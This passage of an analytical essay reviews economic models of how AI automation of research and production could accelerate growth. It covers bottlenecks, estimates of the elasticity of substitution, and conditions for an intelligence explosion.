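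Benjamin Jones adds that much smaller accelerations would still matter. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year would make living standards about 50 times today's after 150 years, rather than about 15 times. The growth rate rises by a factor of about 1.44, the same as in his case where AI does only half of the machine tasks. But he assumes that the faster growth lasts for 150 years, which would take more than one jump in AI's abilities if β is above zero.

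### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

Benjamin Jones wrote partly in response to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much it would speed things up.

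His answer depends on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. Just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes, more intelligence may do little for a science that lacks data. Particle physicists, he notes, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The other limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, the unpredictability of complex systems, the laws of nature, and human constraints such as the rules on drug trials.

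Amodei therefore accepts much of the economists' argument about bottlenecks. But he thinks that a large increase in the number of talented researchers could speed up the major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, and that these discoveries drive most of the field's progress. Benjamin Jones replies that at σ = 0.5 a tenfold speedup is impossible if more than half of human research tasks must be done outside a computer, because the researchers would have to wait for laboratory results.

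Amodei anticipates part of this reply in his essay, where he describes AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has them carried out by laboratory robots it controls or people it instructs. In Benjamin Jones's terms, using a robot removes a task from the human share, while instructing a graduate student does not. If people still had to carry out most of the experiments, AI would help choose better ones but would not automate them.

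Amodei argues, however, that better choices are worth a great deal in biology. The same few researchers often make several of the major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Scientists have known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. On this view, a good idea can save years of lab work, so thinking and experimenting substitute for each other more easily than σ = 0.5 implies.

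The CRISPR case is good evidence that important discoveries can come later than they need to. It is weaker evidence that more intelligence would have made them come sooner, because we know only in hindsight which bacterial oddity was worth pursuing. Many clever researchers would also have had many plausible ideas that led nowhere, and somebody would have had to test those too.

Amodei also expects AI to find ways round these limits over time. For example, it might develop tests on cells that replace experiments on animals, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. The model would then understate the long-run gain, as it would if there were ways round a task in ordinary production.

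### Stages that multiply

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe research as a sequence of four stages in which a team finds a question, forms an idea, designs something to try, and tests it. In a search for a drug, the team might ask how to block a malfunctioning protein, think of a class of molecules that could do it, design a particular molecule, and test whether it binds to the protein.

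Output per scientist is the productivity of the four stages multiplied together, so if AI makes design a hundred times as productive, the whole process becomes a hundred times as productive. This makes the model much more favourable to partial automation than Benjamin Jones's, in which, at σ = 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in one of four equally costly tasks makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

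The difference comes from the effect of better designs on testing. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, design productivity is the chance that a given test succeeds. Raising it from one in a hundred to one in ten means scientists need a tenth as many tests for each success, so a machine that works only on design also saves human work in testing. For a large class of problems, this model seems more realistic than one that treats the stages as separate. However, the saving depends on the software predicting why tests fail, and a molecule that binds well to its target may still be toxic.

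These gains are also limited, because a test's chance of success cannot exceed 100%. If one test in a hundred succeeds now, better design can raise output per scientist at most a hundredfold. Further gains require faster testing or more questions and ideas. Better design lets a smaller team make the same number of discoveries, so total discoveries rise only if the scientists it frees start other projects.

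Agrawal and colleagues expect people to remain necessary because research requires judgement, by which they mean the ability to see what matters in a situation and weigh conflicting aims. Judgement is most important where data are scarce, such as when a physicist decides whether an odd measurement is a discovery or a fault in the instrument. They regard AI as a tool for scientists and argue that better tools bring larger gains when more scientists know how to use them.

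Agrawal and colleagues say openly that this is a working assumption for about ten years. Evidence in one of their footnotes suggests that the assumption may not hold that long. The footnote tracks AI's performance on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In early 2024, leading models struggled to score above 9 per cent. By the end of the year, one system had reached 87.5 per cent. Scores fell to the low single digits on a harder version in 2025, but by January 2026 the best system had reached 54.2 per cent, against 60 per cent for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues still expect a gap to persist across the wide range of fields where human judgement excels, but these results are at best weak support for that expectation.

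### Does an essential task need a person?

A research task can be essential without a human having to do it. An experiment may require pipetting, for example, but a robot's pipetting counts as much as a scientist's. The argument that human bottlenecks limit progress therefore holds only if machines will be unable to do the essential tasks or will cost too much.

In Benjamin Jones's model, people can do every task, and a machine replaces them on a task when it produces more per dollar. A machine that works at half a researcher's speed but costs a tenth as much per hour would therefore replace the researcher. The human share of research shrinks when machines become cheaper or researchers' pay rises, even if the machines become no more capable.

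Mathematics shows how easy it is to assume the premise without noticing. Agrawal and colleagues write that a mathematician must use judgement to verify that a proof strategy suggested by AI is sound. This check is essential, but they also describe Lean, a program that mechanically checks whether a formal proof is correct. That leaves people to judge whether the result is interesting, which is a different and perhaps smaller task.

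New tools can also create work for people. Benjamin Jones cites a discussion in which the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computing transformed key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a high share of the field's important tasks.

Clancy distinguishes more clearly than most between whether a task is essential and whether it is hard to automate. He thinks that a large subset of innovation tasks is essential, so that more data analysis, for example, cannot make up for fewer experiments. He also suspects that the last few per cent will be unusually hard to automate, so full automation will always seem close. A person could accept either claim without the other.

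If the forecast is wrong, bottlenecks can remain even after research no longer needs people. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI may improve the fishermen but does not change what is in the pond. They also point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics limit how far power stations can improve. Energy could then become the bottleneck.

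Time can also be a bottleneck, but Benjamin Jones's model measures progress per dollar and does not include it. A cell culture that needs a week to grow may cost very little, but nobody can start the next experiment until it is ready. If the experiments are independent of each other, as Amodei thinks many of the major discoveries in biology are, a laboratory can grow a thousand cultures at once. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten experiments still take ten weeks.

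## Theory: whether automating a few research fields is enough

Benjamin Jones's double bottleneck implies that AI must speed up research in most fields before the whole economy accelerates. But in his model, progress in one field doesn't speed up research in the others. In practice, better chips and software are themselves research tools, and cheaper AI lets biologists and engineers get more done. If a few fields provide tools for all the others, automating those few might do much to accelerate the whole economy.

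*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that quite modest automation could bring explosive growth if it reaches the right fields and bottlenecks do not hold growth back. Avoiding bottlenecks matters at least as much as automating the right fields.

### Two feedback loops

The model divides the economy into production, software research, hardware research and all other research. Software research makes AI algorithms more efficient, hardware research improves chips, and other research raises total factor productivity. AI does some share of the human tasks in each sector. The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips there are, how much each can calculate, and how much useful work the software gets out of each calculation.

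In a technological loop, more AI labour leads to more software and hardware research, which produces more AI labour for the same money. That labour can also work on every other research field. In an economic loop, AI labour raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

Whether the loops can sustain themselves depends on how much further AI labour eventually results from a 1 per cent increase in its stock. Growth is explosive if that further increase is more than 1 per cent.

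If AI does a tenth of the human tasks in hardware research and σ = 1, then 1 per cent more AI labour raises the field's research effort by 0.1 per cent. A field's return to research is the percentage by which its technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 per cent and stays there (1/β in the idea production function). For chips the return is about 5, so they eventually improve by about 0.5 per cent, and the supply of AI labour grows by the same percentage.

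Adding up all four activities gives the condition for explosive growth:

1 × software research + 5 × hardware research + 0.53 × other research + 1 × production > 1

Each name stands for the share of human tasks in that activity that AI does.

### Where the weights come from

The return to research is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Two of the three estimates come from Bloom and colleagues. Across the US economy, research effort has grown by roughly 4 per cent a year since the 1930s and productivity by about a third of that, for a return of 0.32. In computer chips, research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year and transistor density by about 35 per cent, for a return of 5.

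Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but they improved so quickly that returns to chip research diminished much more slowly than returns to research in the economy as a whole.

The evidence for software is thinner. In an earlier presentation, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and his co-authors list a return of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. They use a weight of 1.

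Production and other research add to AI labour only by enlarging the economy, which can then buy more chips. Labour earns 60 per cent of income in the model, so 1 per cent more labour in production raises output by 0.6 per cent at first. Output rises by the full 1 per cent once buildings and equipment have grown in proportion, so production has a weight of 1. The same growth in capital turns a 0.32 per cent productivity gain into 0.53 per cent more output (0.32 divided by 0.6).

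The condition depends heavily on the return of 5 for hardware research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that this figure assumes the chip industry gained nothing from progress in other industries. The industry presumably benefited a good deal from better lasers, chemicals and computers, so the true return to its own research is lower.

### Working the condition

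| What AI automates | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of tasks in every activity | 1.0 | at the threshold |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.0 | at the threshold |
| all software research, nothing else | 1.0 | at the threshold |
| all other research, nothing else | 0.53 | below it |
| all software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | explosive growth |

The four weights add up to about 7.5, so automating the same share of every activity reaches the threshold at 13 per cent. If the return in hardware were 2 instead of 5, the figure would be 22 per cent.

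Growth picks up well before the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and his co-authors put the automation needed to double long-run growth at 8 per cent of tasks. That would be a lasting acceleration without explosive growth. (They also write that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much for explosive growth as automating one in production. On the weights above, ten is roughly the ratio to other research, and the ratio to production is five.)

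Automating all of software research only just reaches the threshold, where growth is steady, if the software return is rounded to 1. With the chess program's return, the acceleration would fade, while with the return for other software it would be explosive.

The most quoted result comes from a simulation in which output becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and 5 per cent of tasks are automated elsewhere. This case exceeds the threshold by 0.33, of which hardware research contributes 0.25. Davidson and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and note that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output.

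*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)* also points out that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time needed for each round of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. That is easier to imagine for software than for hardware, where each round includes designing, manufacturing and installing a chip. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and the difference would matter little for most practical purposes.

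### What bottlenecks do to the condition

All these figures are based on σ = 1, as in Zeira's model, so enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider an important feature of the economics of AI.

When σ = 1, AI's share of labour costs in an activity equals the share of tasks it does, however plentiful AI becomes. When σ is below 1, AI's cost share falls as AI becomes more plentiful. The condition then depends on the cost share, because that share determines how much a further 1 per cent of AI labour adds.

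Suppose σ is 0.5, AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every activity, and each task gets the same amount of labour whether AI or people do it. AI then accounts for 13 per cent of labour costs, and the economy is at the threshold. If AI labour then grows tenfold but AI takes over no new tasks, its share of labour costs falls to 1.5 per cent and the sum in the condition drops from 1 to about 0.1.

AI therefore has to keep taking over tasks to maintain its cost share. The relation is

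human cost / AI cost = (unautomated tasks / automated tasks)^(1/σ) × (AI labour / human labour)^((1−σ)/σ)

For the left-hand side to stay constant while AI labour grows x-fold relative to human labour, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks must fall by a factor of x^(1−σ). If σ = 0.5 and AI labour rises tenfold, that ratio must fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The table starts from 13 per cent and applies this rule repeatedly.

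| AI labour relative to human labour | Tasks AI must do, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting point | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 10 times as much | 43% | 32% | 19% |
| 100 times | 79% | 60% | 27% |
| 1,000 times | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| 10,000 times | 99% | 94% | 49% |

Automation might have to proceed very quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by two thirds a year. If all that computing power ran AI workers, and the software gains applied to running them as well as training them, AI labour would grow about tenfold a year and each row of the table would represent one year. At σ = 0.5, the share of all tasks, including manual ones, that AI performs would then have to rise from 13 to 83 per cent in three years,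 whereas at σ = 0.8 it would have to reach only 37 per cent.

If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires the share of tasks that AI does to eventually approach 100 per cent. For output to become infinite on a certain date, AI must take over the last human task by that date. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion when automation advances fast enough. They are right, but the dispute is mostly about whether automation can advance that fast all the way to the last task.

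This makes the six-year result look much less secure. Suppose AI does all software research but still only 5 per cent of tasks in other activities. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in AI labour cuts its cost share there from 5 to about 0.5 per cent, and the sum falls from 1.33 to 1.03. A slightly lower return to software research would then end the explosion.

Even explosive growth in AI labour might raise GDP only slightly. If AI can do only 5 per cent of production tasks and σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of it raises output by about 11 per cent, even when the displaced workers move to other tasks. Any larger gain would have to come from new inventions. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms but not at the broader skills that most work requires. In either case, unlimited growth in AI research could produce only a one-time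 rise in output in the rest of the economy.

### Capability and efficiency in AI research

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to measure whether automation is advancing fast enough in AI research. He holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software.

He separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of computing. A model without this distinction implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

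An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI labour accumulates on the tasks it can already do, while the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Research effort can then never exceed the combined labour of the existing people and machines, and diminishing returns eventually slow progress.

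Tadepalli turns each requirement into a return that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he estimates that each year AI gets about 2.5 times as much work out of the same computing, while research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second, both in logarithms, gives a return of 1.07. The software weight in the four-part condition is the same kind of return and is also very close to 1.

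Measuring capability is harder, because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones machines can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which the AI evaluation non-profit METR defines as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's test set that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. He attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to better software and sets σ at 0.61, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

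Both returns exceed 1, but neither estimate is precise. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the inputs over the range of published evidence, and both requirements held in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, as it was in 80 per cent of the simulations.

The capability estimate is probably too high. It implies that the share of research left to people has recently been falling about twelvefold a year, counting gains from both extra computing and better software. That is a lot to infer from 96 tasks short enough for people to complete in timed sessions, when much real research consists of projects that take months. Still, the capability return is about 1.4 at the low end of his range for how task lengths are spread, with the other inputs unchanged.

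Tadepalli acknowledges a more serious weakness in his efficiency estimate, which is that his model leaves out the computing researchers use for experiments, such as training small models to test an idea. Past progress depended on those experiments as well as on people, so Cunningham and colleagues measure research effort as an average of all inputs, weighted by spending. They cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models and that the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If computing makes up the rest of the cost and experiments have grown as fast as the stock of chips, Tadepalli's efficiency return falls from 1.07 to about 0.85, and there is no explosion.

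How much the experiments matter depends on whether better ideas can replace them. Epoch AI is pessimistic about this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and Epoch AI calculates that the same figure in AI research would stop a software-only explosion before software became ten times as efficient. But no one has a reliable figure for AI research. The estimates in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) range from no substitution to easy substitution.

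Cunningham and colleagues estimate three links in the feedback loop separately: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, and how much software improvements raise AI's abilities. They measure AI's abilities on an index that combines many tests. By their calculation, the acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents were launched, and they think it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call this calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

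### Automating production or automating research

Anton Korinek co-wrote both the paper that gives the four-part condition and the review with Philip Trammell, but the two differ in emphasis. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would almost certainly raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

If machines can do all the work of production, they can also build more machines, and the supply of workers no longer limits growth. Natural resources would still be a limit, but they earn less than 5 per cent of income. In one of Trammell and Korinek's cases, full automation raises capital's share of income from 33 per cent to 95 per cent, and the rest goes to land. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year then supports output growth of 20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent before. This assumes that resources do not become a much tighter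 bottleneck as the economy grows.

Automating research while people still do the production has a smaller lasting effect. With a return to research of one third, it would raise long-run productivity growth from a third of population growth today to half of it. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, productivity growth would rise permanently from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year, which is far from explosive.

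The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The world has about as many human researchers, and the combined computing power of these chips has been doubling roughly every ten months. The resulting burst of invention might fade if people remained necessary in production, but it could also produce machines that replace them there, in which case the acceleration would become permanent.

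They also argue that research by machines might have higher returns than research by people. As the number of human researchers grows, their average ability tends to fall, whereas a company can run any number of copies of its best model. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that the economy-wide return would be about three fifths without this fall in ability. The weight on other research would then rise from 0.53 to 1, so automating all of it would reach the threshold without any contribution from software or hardware.

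On the other hand, if experiments must be done in sequence, adding researchers can bring progress closer to a maximum speed but cannot raise that maximum. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that inventors may depend on what firms learn by making and selling things. Research could then grow no faster than the economy that supplies this information, however many virtual researchers there were.

Epoch AI goes further and argues that most of AI's effect on growth will come from automating ordinary work. Research by private firms accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of the 1.9 per cent annual growth in US labour productivity between 1988 and 2022. Public research contributed a similar amount, so all formal research accounts for roughly a fifth of the total. Investment in equipment and buildings accounts for about half, and much of the rest comes from better management, practical experience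 and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

These figures are good evidence about where AI could earn the most money today, but weaker evidence about feedback. Chip design employs a tiny fraction of the workforce but has a weight of 5 because better chips increase the supply of AI labour for everything else. The two sides hardly disagree about research in general. Epoch AI calculates that research is half as important to output as labour even under the estimates by Bloom and colleagues, and Davidson and colleagues give other research about half the weight of production.

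Epoch AI disagrees with Trammell and Korinek about whether AI will automate research or ordinary work first. Epoch AI went through 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so Epoch AI expects wide automation of ordinary work before full automation of research. Trammell and Korinek cite a study of 11 groups of occupations in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. Exposure only means that AI can help with many of the tasks, so both findings could be right.

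Medical science is a poor guide to the fields that matter most in the four-part condition. Software research takes place almost entirely on computers, so AI could automate it well before it can prepare a tissue sample. Hardware research carries more weight in the condition, but it also depends on factories and physical tests, so Epoch AI's argument is stronger there.

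## Statistical estimates of how strong bottlenecks are

In nearly every model so far, the gain from partial automation depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks. Nobody has measured this directly, because statistical offices record wages, machines and output but not how much bookkeeping or welding gets done. Economists have instead estimated σ between things they can count, mostly machines and workers, and it is uncertain how far those estimates apply to tasks.

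### Machines and workers

Economists usually estimate σ from its definition, by measuring how much firms change their ratio of machines to workers when relative costs change. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 3 per cent more machines per worker, σ is about 0.3. If they use 10 per cent more, σ is 1, and the shares of income going to machines and workers stay the same.

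Economists have published thousands of such estimates. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is the mean after substantial corrections in a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues. The uncorrected mean is 0.9. Gechert and colleagues attribute at least half of the difference to publication bias (the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others) and the rest to choices of method, such as comparing whole countries. In a meta-analysis of US estimates, Knoblach and colleagues arrive at a range of 0.45 to 0.87.

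Oberfield and Raval (2021) used data on individual factories to estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in US manufacturing. When wages rise, a factory can buy more machines, and customers can switch to factories that employ fewer people. Combining the two effects gives an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7. Young (2025) fitted a production function with capital, labour and purchased inputs to US industry data and found an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5.

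All these values are below 1, which supports the idea that no amount of one input can fully replace another. But they are consistent with a wide range of gains. The table uses the earlier formula to show the gains if AI made a third of the economy infinitely productive and nothing else changed.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Output rises to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Gechert and colleagues, corrected mean | 1.2 times |
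| 0.45 | bottom of Knoblach and colleagues' range | 1.4 times |
| 0.7 | top of Oberfield and Raval's range | 2.6 times |
| 0.87 | top of Knoblach and colleagues' range | 15 times |
| 0.9 | uncorrected average of the literature | 38 times |

Disagreements at the low end hardly matter, while those near 1 change the answer completely.

### From machines and workers to tasks

Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower than σ between machines and workers. When wages rise, firms do more of the work that machines already perform, and they also hand some human tasks over to machines. Only the first response reflects σ between tasks. If wages rise by 10 per cent and each response adds 3 per cent to the number of machines per worker, an economist will measure a σ of 0.6 between machines and workers, although σ between tasks is 0.3. A model that uses 0.6 and then adds automation separately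 counts the second response twice.

Jones and Tonetti still used 0.5 in slides from January 2026, but lowered it to 0.3 in their March draft. By their own reasoning, even 0.3 may be too high, because it is an estimate for machines and workers, which makes it an upper limit for tasks.

Their argument holds if each task is done entirely by a machine or entirely by a person, but Coey disputes that tasks divide this way. When people and machines share a task, the measured elasticity partly reflects how well they work together, which is weak evidence of whether more of one task can make up for less of another.

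A bigger problem is that claims about AI extrapolate far beyond the data. These estimates come from the ordinary movements of wages and machine prices across regions and decades, while the claims concern inputs that become a thousand times more plentiful, or infinitely so. The standard formula keeps σ constant over that whole range, but economists chose it largely for convenience. Firms might use up the easy substitutions first, so that σ falls as the imbalance grows. Or σ might rise, because firms with enough incentive and time might redesign their products to avoid the expensive task. Computing is the one input that has become vastly cheaper in recent decades, and its falling share of income fits a σ below 1.

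### Strong and weak co-authors

Benjamin Jones's value of 0.5 for research comes from *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019), a study of 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. Ahmadpoor and Jones gave each author an index based on how often others cite that person's work, then tested which kind of average of the team members' indexes best predicts citations of their joint work. In the median field, the best predictor was close to the harmonic mean, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. If one author has an index of 100 and the other 10, the ordinary average is 55 but the harmonic mean is about 18, so the weaker author largely determines the pair's expected citations.

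This is good evidence that a strong colleague cannot fully make up for a weak one. Its bearing on AI is less clear, because it compares people with other people and includes no variation in machines. Scientists also choose their co-authors. A famous scientist who writes with an unknown one may be helping a student with a minor project, in which case the paper gets few citations because the project is minor, not because the student is a bottleneck. The differences between scientists are also small compared with the hundredfold and infinite improvements in Benjamin Jones's model.

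### Chips and AI researchers

The value of σ matters most for acceleration in AI research. An AI that could replace its own developers would multiply the number of researchers but not the chips available for experiments. Whitfill and Wu work out the consequences.

If σ between researchers and computing power is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, however many artificial researchers there are. Progress could then become explosive only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced, meaning a negative β in the idea production function. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since it would let a fixed human staff set off an explosion without help from AI. If σ is above 1, chips impose no such limit, and the condition for explosive progress is the one from the previous section, that the return to software research exceeds 1.

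One study estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, computing power and the price of renting it. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The simplest version of the estimate gives a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power replace each other easily.

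The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. To find out whether an idea works on its best model, a company has to test it on a model of similar size, and the best models have grown enormously. The price of such an experiment has therefore risen faster than researchers' pay, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. When buyers do this as an input becomes relatively more expensive, they are treating it as hard to replace. The resulting estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

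If researchers and computing start with equal weight, a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would do about 330 times as much research at σ = 2.58, but no more than before at σ = 0.

The second estimate is particularly hard to trust. The companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it is always a third of what they use for training, a ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company can run the same for every company and every year. Training computing also appears on both sides of the equation, which makes the very close fit (an R² of 0.98) much less impressive. The estimate therefore measures only whether staff numbers moved with relative prices after accounting for the scale of training, and they hardly did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that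 this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

The first estimate uses better data but fails a simple check. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but it fell from 2.58 to below zero. Both estimates also use headcounts that mix researchers with sales and office staff, and pay figures that Whitfill and Wu partly inferred from job postings and salary websites. The data cover only four companies during a boom, which is a weak basis for any regression.

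According to the paper, the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. If a researcher can predict how a method will perform from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill fixed, but an AI that was better at it than people would loosen the limit even at σ = 0.

More than a year later, Cunningham and colleagues still cite these estimates when they list computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck, alongside data and the chips for training.

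### What a new machine adds to growth

Jones and Tonetti instead take σ as given and ask what US productivity since 1950 then implies about machines and people.

A firm moves a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. If machines improve gradually, this happens when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. Suppose a weld costs $1 by hand, while a robot's weld costs $1.50 at first, $1.20 some years later, and eventually $1. The factory then switches, and its costs stay the same. The savings come later, because the robot keeps improving while the welder hardly does. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, and wages and the price of capital don't change, the robot's weld will cost about half as much as the welder's twenty years after the switch.

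How much growth automation has caused therefore depends on how long after the switch one keeps counting, because the switch itself adds nothing and the large gains come later. Jones and Tonetti compare this with new firms' contribution to growth. New firms account for nearly all growth if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new, but for very little if firms like Apple and Google count as new only in their first year.

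The accounting uses one equation:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity, such as higher-quality products or a worse allocation of workers among firms. Jones and Tonetti find it by subtraction. Labour productivity adjusted for labour's share grew by 2.3 per cent a year. At σ = 0.3, the steady automation of tasks added 2.4 points a year by concentrating workers on fewer tasks, so the baseline is about −0.1 per cent a year. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital earned 35 per cent of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people to account for the gap between TFP growth and the baseline.

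This depends on which tasks machines take over first. Jones and Tonetti assume that on average they are tasks on which people are relatively expensive. They appeal to Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Humans evolved to walk and see over millions of years, but did not evolve to play chess. If the assumption is right, 3.6 points is a minimum.

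Growth accounting can also reveal automation without any judgement about tasks, by assigning one productivity figure to all capital and another to all labour. Between 1950 and 2023 the figure for labour rose by 2.3 per cent a year and the figure for capital fell by 1 per cent a year. Young had found the same pattern in industry data. The figure for capital fell even though machines did not get worse, because automation spread them over more tasks. When σ is below 1, having less capital for each task shows up as falling productivity.

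### Freezing automation in 1950

To measure automation's whole contribution, Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Annual TFP growth would have lost about 1.0 of its 1.2 points, the 87 per cent loss reported earlier. Capital's share of income, which actually rose to 42 per cent by 2023, would have fallen to almost zero, so further improvement in machines would have added almost nothing.

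The same exercise for single industries gives lower figures.

| Sector | Automation frozen in | Actual TFP growth a year | Machines' advantage over people a year | Share of TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
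| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

Jones and Tonetti explain the gap mainly by the dates, since the loss has longer to build up when automation stops in 1950. The dates cannot explain the result for agriculture, where automation also stops in 1950, so they point instead to capital's large share of income, which takes longer to shrink, and to the smaller advantage of machines.

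Computers are by far the fastest-growing sector in the table, yet freezing automation reduces their growth by only a fifth. Their baseline growth rate is as high as 9 per cent a year, presumably because chips kept getting better. An industry can evidently grow very fast by improving its product, without machines taking over many more of its tasks.

The freeze is also more an accounting exercise than a prediction. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that inventors respond to what machines can be used for. If machines could not have taken on any new tasks after 1950, engineers would probably have put more effort into tools that help people do their own tasks better, and the loss would have been smaller than 87 per cent.

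### How a language model dated automation

The accounting requires an estimate of how fast machines took over tasks, which no statistical office publishes. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the historical literature and produce one. For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one at intervals of about ten years. The equally weighted average of these estimates for private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. The human share thus fell from 67 to 19 per cent, or by about 1.7 per cent a year.

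Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and, in their January draft, the key "weak link" in their results. They planned to repeat the exercise many times to obtain margins of error, but the March draft does not yet have them.

The published instructions tell the model not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised, such as painting car bodies. This could fill the list with automated tasks and so exaggerate the speed of automation. The instructions for the car industry also tell the model to consider "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the version for agriculture. This slip shows how rough the procedure was, though it may be harmless. Historical sources may also bias the estimates, because people tend to write more about the arrival of a new machine than about the workshops that carried on without it.

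### How much the result depends on σ and the automation rate

The next table shows their results for private business under different assumptions. The rows for σ = 0 and σ = 0.75 and the last row are from the January slides. The other rows are from the March draft.

| σ | Automation rate | Baseline growth a year, at most | Machines' advantage a year, at least | Share of TFP growth lost, at least |
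|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 0.7% | 1.2 points | 45% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
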